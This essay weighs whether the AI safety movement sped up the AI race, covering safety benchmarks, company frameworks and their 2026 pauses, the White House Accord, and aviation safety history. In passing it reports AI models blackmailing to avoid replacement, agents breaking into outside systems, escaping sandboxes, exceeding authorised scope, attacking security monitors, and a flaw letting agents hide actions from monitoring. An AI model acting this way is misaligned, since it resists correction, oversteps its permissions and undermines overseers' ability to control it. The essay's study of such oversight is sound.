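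The number of competitors may matter more than the date. A cautious company can slow down on its own if it is well ahead, but with two close rivals it risks losing its place. The movement made such close rivalry more likely by helping to create OpenAI and then Anthropic.

### Influence from the inside

The strongest reply to the charge is that someone was going to build these systems anyway, and that safety-minded people inside the leading companies have changed how they are built. The order in which companies published safety frameworks, which set rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gives the second point some support. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Meta and xAI, where safety advocates had less influence, didn't publish theirs until 2025. Companies have since broken or weakened some of the promises in these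 frameworks, but outsiders could at least check whether they were kept.

Insiders have also published unflattering findings about their employers' products. Anthropic researchers designed fictional scenarios in which AI models could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and reported that Anthropic's own models sometimes did. A member of the team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to make the risk vivid enough to feel real to policymakers. Independent researchers now use these scenarios in their own tests. An outside group could have done the same work, but it would probably have come later and received less attention.

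Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, has moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Few jobs outside an AI company give someone as much influence over how an AI system treats its users.

But this reply shows only that OpenAI and Anthropic behave better than they would have without such people. The relevant comparison is with a world in which those companies were weaker or did not exist. Google, where DeepMind's founders worked, would probably have led in that world. One of those founders, Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Google had been slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot. It is far from obvious that Google in the lead would have been less careful than three competing companies.

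Insiders are also a small minority, about one employee in thirty by Glass.ai's count.

### Safetywashing

Part of the charge is that some "safety" research was really capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. To test how easily this could happen, the researchers checked whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) simply because they are more capable.

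The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, 0% means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

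| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
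| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. The result can depend on small details of a test. Two closely related measures of whether a model's confidence is justified had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy.

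Ren and colleagues suggest that work can be mislabelled as safety research because people assume that anything a safety team publishes counts, because companies want to look responsible, and because researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a test as a safety result when its designers had meant it only to check reading comprehension.

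A property with a high correlation can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models grow and that safety researchers should spend their time on something else. The study's conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive is less convincing. Theorists worry about systems that behave well until they have the power not to, and a test of which chatbot answers people like provides almost no evidence about that.

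Later studies mostly confirm that models do not become safer just by becoming more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models would choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on Ren's scale) between safety and general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the most capable models often scored lower on safety in tests involving hazardous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: GPT-5 can help design a weapon, whereas GPT-2 was too weak to do so.

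Researchers agree less on whether safety is a single quality. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that models which do well on one kind of aligned behaviour tend to do well on others. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that separate benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models quite differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising when another agent's behaviour was harmless.

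Wang and colleagues also found that answering "unsafe" every time beat five of the 21 models on a benchmark that asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. This strategy scored 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure. In another comparison, an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. Ren's sample of 26 models is not much larger, so the moderate correlations in the table are less reliable than the extreme ones.

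### Where trainees go, and what they could earn

The limited evidence does not show that safety training programmes mainly supplied staff for the race. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, and two more alumni who replied late said the same. The true share is probably higher, because people who had moved to capabilities work had some reason not to reply.

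The survey also counted jobs on AI companies' safety teams as alignment work, although a few respondents in such jobs ticked both boxes. Alignment and capabilities work overlap in these jobs, as they did in RLHF, because a safety researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. A survey of trainees would also miss the most consequential moves into capabilities work, which were those of senior people such as Anthropic's founders.

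Higher pay draws people to the AI companies. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs starting at roughly $300,000, plus shares that have since made many employees rich. Pay at non-profits varies too much for a single comparison, but a MATS fellow's stipend is equivalent to about $65,000 a year. A government researcher could therefore raise their salary by half or more without leaving safety work, and could then switch to capabilities work without changing employer.

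## What became of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

Staff who care about safety can restrain an AI company only if it keeps its promises under competitive pressure. Since 2023, the main promises have been safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened or dropped some of their most demanding promises. Yet in 2026 both companies stopped expensive work for safety reasons, sometimes when they hadn't promised to.

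### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model might do that would make it dangerous. The company tests new models against the threshold, and a model that crosses it needs certain safeguards. The company's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough to go ahead. If not, the company should stop until they are.

OpenAI went through these steps in public with its model GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

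The tests began with ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and, separately, turned an ordinary user account into full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

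The safeguards had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting without permission. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that could help criminals. In a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To check for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, tested without the safeguards of its public version, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it would release Astra soon, with its strongest hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers.

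OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided what counted as sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5% lets through about one such request in twelve, which other safeguards have to catch. A capable model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

### From an evaluator's proposal to law

The idea came from METR, which proposed "responsible scaling policies" in 2023. Anthropic, the first company to publish one, borrowed its scale of safety levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the next level.

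In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carried no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below the company's own thresholds.

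METR later counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, compared with the 20 that had signed. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it that August. Google had a framework on time, but in March 2025 it made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before it published any safety details. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul promises, which Google denied.

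Legislators then turned parts of the idea into law. *United States*, a survey of the American rules by the lawyer Tam, describes a California act that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice sets out how to do so with a framework. Companies may comply in other ways, and Meta refused to sign the code.

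Under the California act, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company as rich as Anthropic. A company can also rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law does little to stop companies from making weaker promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing changes to the framework.

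### Promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more computing power. OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the compute and no way for outsiders to check whether it had.

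Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it the promised 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research teams. It has never published how much computing power the original team received. The promise was unlikely to be kept, because computing power was the resource OpenAI's product teams most wanted and nobody outside the company could measure how much the team got.

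In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that this did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause makes some sense, because holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in *Path to Astra*, where it claimed that Astra met the existing standard.

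Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if only the careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

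This argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had strong competitors. Anthropic had hoped then that other companies would make similar promises and that governments would make them binding, but this happened only in part. The promise to stop under certain conditions was also easy to make while those conditions were far off. Anthropic's models then became much more capable, and it gave up the pledge as the conditions came closer.

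### The pauses of 2026

Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most capable models several times. Most of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards.

| Company and time | What it held back | What prompted this | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of models meant for release | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Resumed after two weeks |
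| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier RL environments and external cyber evaluations | Its models had entered outside systems during tests | The RL pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
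| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident | Due to start in January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

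Accidents, more than thresholds, led to OpenAI's other pauses. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. If an alarm suggests that a model has broken an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

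Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools, but had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest. It conceded that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported its decision to revise the document. On 18 November, OpenAI published a new framework covering a model's whole life cycle, according to InfoQ's Chinese report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The early frameworks had paid most attention to what customers might do with a finished model, whereas the accidents of 2026 happened while companies were still training or testing their models.

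None of these pauses stopped all work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold.

The September pause was the broadest and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and moved training to what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". Models there practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

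OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and outsiders learned of the restart about three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

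Anthropic's November delay had the least to do with an emergency. No security incident prompted it, according to *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as a postponement of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general releases, but most accounts agree with Lotz. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay would last at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (*‘Beyond our control’*, The Business Times).

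UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, along with the delay, dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these projects would make up part of the lost time.

Anthropic also began a trial rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer period, 60 to 90 days, on everyone. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February that a company acting alone can restrain itself only so far. The six-week delay is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's claim that stopping would help nobody, though a stop of six weeks sets a company back much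 less than one of unknown length, and Anthropic's main rival had recently paused too.

InfoQ quotes users who accused both companies of exploiting fear to win protection from Google, Chinese companies and open-source developers. The companies do benefit if their rivals also have to slow down. But both had paused at their own expense before any law applied to their rivals, and OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of its announcement, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

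The companies have therefore shown that they will sometimes give something up to be cautious. They chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to restart, and every completed pause of known length was short compared with the months it takes to develop a leading model. Their leaders do not claim that these pauses are enough. Grande (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies pointed to their own pauses while asking for tighter rules.

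### Outside grades

Several outside groups grade AI companies' safety work. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

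In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems much more capable than today's. These grades came before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before the pauses.

The grades depend on the judgement of a few people chosen by an organisation with strong views of its own. They also reward disclosure, because the panel can give little credit for safeguards a company keeps secret. The large gap between the top three and the rest is more informative than the small differences among the top three.

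In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary promises they made to the Biden White House in 2023. They scored the companies on publicly visible evidence for each promise. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, which explains some of the low scores, but the public had to take this promise on trust.

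### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a new set of promises to another president. They and Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

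- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text in which the signatories called the measures critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers include no threshold at which a company must stop. They go further than Seoul in having people outside the development teams check the work. They also cover Meta and xAI, which had been slower than their rivals to publish frameworks.

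No law enforces these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company can therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still claim to comply. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The loophole is real, although her firm sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules.

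The accord could still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company advertised its audits and then skipped them, the commission could use that as evidence in such an investigation.

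In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other assessors and presented them as fulfilling the AI Responsibility Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks that may be true, but says the agreements fall well short of Sam Altman's separate promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

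Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the schedule does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

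The accord left open whether "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a mandate to act on AI but no agreement yet on what form that action will take. Amodei has asked for risk assessments before each new training run, outside testing, and a regulator with the power to halt a model's development. He argues that only a law can make every company comply, including those that would otherwise gain by waiting for their rivals to pause.

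## Aviation: learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation also depends on competing companies to run dangerous machines safely, but it relies less on their promises. When a plane crashes or nearly does, people outside the company usually find out, work out why, and press somebody to fix the cause. MIT News reports that passengers are about 39 times safer per boarding than in 1968–1977, according to a calculation co-authored by MIT professor Arnold Barnett. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened under the same system, when information did not reach the people who needed it.

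### How a near miss becomes a warning

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling other pilots. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, United also reported it to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

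The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts. But pilots who used it had to admit their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded largely by the FAA.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the agency handles the reports that pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants submit when something goes wrong. A safety analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender, even replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ". If the report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can act on it. The most useful reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints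 extracts.

A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) connects such leniency with a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish honest mistakes.

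NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 3,000 reports a year at first and 32,000 a year by 1997. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether flying is becoming more dangerous, because reporting is voluntary and some people report mainly for protection from penalties. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* points out that Britain and the European Union make some reports compulsory. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

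A 2017 case shows how reporting can help. An airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. They reported it through a similar programme that the FAA runs with airlines, explaining that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the report led to a quick repair before other crews could make the same mistake. An inspector who had simply punished the pilots might never have learned that the runway lights were out.

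### Investigators who cannot punish

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates even if no one volunteers information. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so the board had to investigate another part of its own department. In the mid-1970s Congress moved the board out of the department. Its reason, quoted by the aviation news service AIN (2017), was that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency.

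The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine a company or change a rule. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends improvements. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide things. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts to its investigations. The board needs their knowledge of the aircraft, but their involvement also gives companies with a stake in the findings a place in the inquiry.

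United Flight 173 shows the value of looking past the person who made the mistake. In December 1978 the crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The captain had failed to watch the fuel, but the other crew members knew it was running low and hadn't got him to act. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to speak more assertively. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, drawing on ASRS reports, and United soon began what the industry now calls crew resource management.

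Airlines around the world adopted the training. Pilots generally like it and work together better in simulators afterwards, but crashes are too rare for anyone to measure how many lives it has saved. In 1989, another United flight lost its flight controls over Iowa. The captain credited the training with helping his crew reach a runway, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

According to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2025), 82% of the NTSB's recommendations have led to improvements that the board considers acceptable. The others can remain unresolved for years. For example, the board has long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, which the FAA used to say was unnecessary. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes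 amid battle in Washington* reports that the FAA now supports the technology, but that in March 2026 Congress was still arguing over competing bills to require it.

### How much did the Commercial Aviation Safety Team achieve?

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. In 1997 the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described CAST's work in AeroSafety World (2007).

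CAST began with crashes in which a plane flies into the ground under the pilot's control, usually because the crew don't know where they are. One group of experts took ten well-documented crashes, wrote out the sequence of events in each and listed 106 measures that might have prevented the crashes. A second group asked whether each measure would work, who would pay, how long it would take and whether the public would accept it. Eight projects passed this review, each with named organisations, dates and costs. CAST repeated the process for landing accidents and loss of control. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation was represented by senior officials who could commit it to act.

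CAST later relied less on data from crashes and more on data from ordinary flights. Airlines pool this data in a programme whose members operated 99% of American commercial airline flights by 2018. CAST also uses the data to check its remedies. Systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground had almost ended one type of crash, but voluntary reports showed that the systems sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were beginning to ignore them. CAST found the conditions that caused the false alarms and introduced two changes, after which pilots reported fewer false alarms.

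The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* page on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, attributes the fall to CAST's measures, but the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Matthews's figure of 73% by 2007 comes from a model. CAST scored past accidents by severity, estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one, and added up the results. The figure's accuracy therefore depends on those estimates.

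Some of the measured fall would probably have happened anyway. Barnett found that flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. Halving American risk would account for 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving 33 to explain. This split is rough because Barnett's figures cover the whole world and the long trend itself came from many earlier safety efforts. Chance also matters, because CAST's baseline of 1987–1996 included most of the bad run that led to its founding, and such runs are usually followed by better years.

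Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few can change the result. The *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) covers 65 accidents over 23 years, but their combined risk is only 13.9 full planeloads. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one planeload, and a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. There was also no similar country without such a team to compare against. CAST very likely deserves some of the credit, especially for the near disappearance of crashes into the ground, which its measures targeted. But the FAA also made the warning systems compulsory, so regulation deserves part of the credit even there.

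CAST estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year. The team chose measures with a high return and left out those that cost a lot for little extra safety, so airlines had good reason to cooperate.

### Profits and accidents

Airlines may spend less on safety when money is short. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled the expected number of accidents as D × exp(Xβ), where D is an airline's number of flights, X its characteristics and β their effects. The characteristics included average flight length, experience, foreign flights and the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Accidents themselves cost airlines money, so using the previous year's margin reduced the risk of confusing cause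 and effect. She also allowed for the general improvement in safety over time.

In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is not quite distinguishable from zero by the usual 5% standard, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This is evidence against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

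The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, and she found no clear effect for the largest. She suggested this might be because the FAA watches the largest airlines more closely or because they can borrow more easily. The differences between size groups were inconclusive in the accident data but much clearer for less serious incidents, although airlines may differ in how many incidents they report. She found no rise in accident risk after the American government ended its control of fares and routes in 1978.

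BYU News reports that a later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were either far above or far below their goals. Each 10% deviation from the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who are close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. Together the studies suggest that financial pressure affects safety even under strict regulation, but their findings differ on when it is most dangerous.

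### The 737 MAX

Boeing was under pressure from competition even though it was making record profits when the 737 MAX entered service in 2017. It had launched the plane in 2011 in response to a more fuel-efficient Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could make its nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

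The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. This is called delegated certification. Boeing chose, managed and paid about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA kept much of the 737 MAX's certification for itself at first, then handed most of it to Boeing. Delegation gives the work to the people who know the aircraft best, but their careers depend on the company seeking approval.

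Boeing withheld information that the FAA and pilots needed. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators later found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about this test but hadn't told the agency. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need, though a jury acquitted one of them in 2022. Neither the group's report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if pilots needed simulator sessions.

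The first Boeing 737 MAX crash followed a near miss, as the TWA crash had. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with repeated nose-down commands, switched off the electric trim system and landed safely. Their written report omitted the most important symptoms and the switches they had used. The next day the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

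The FAA then told pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure, without mentioning MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. An American captain had written to ASRS in November 2018 that the flight manual was inadequate, but confidential reporting offered little protection against software that Boeing had hidden from pilots until the first crash. This time investigators and regulators had identified the danger after one accident but still acted too slowly to prevent the next.

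In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it bars companies from putting improper pressure on those employees. It still lets the FAA delegate work to manufacturers, because the agency could not do all of it itself.

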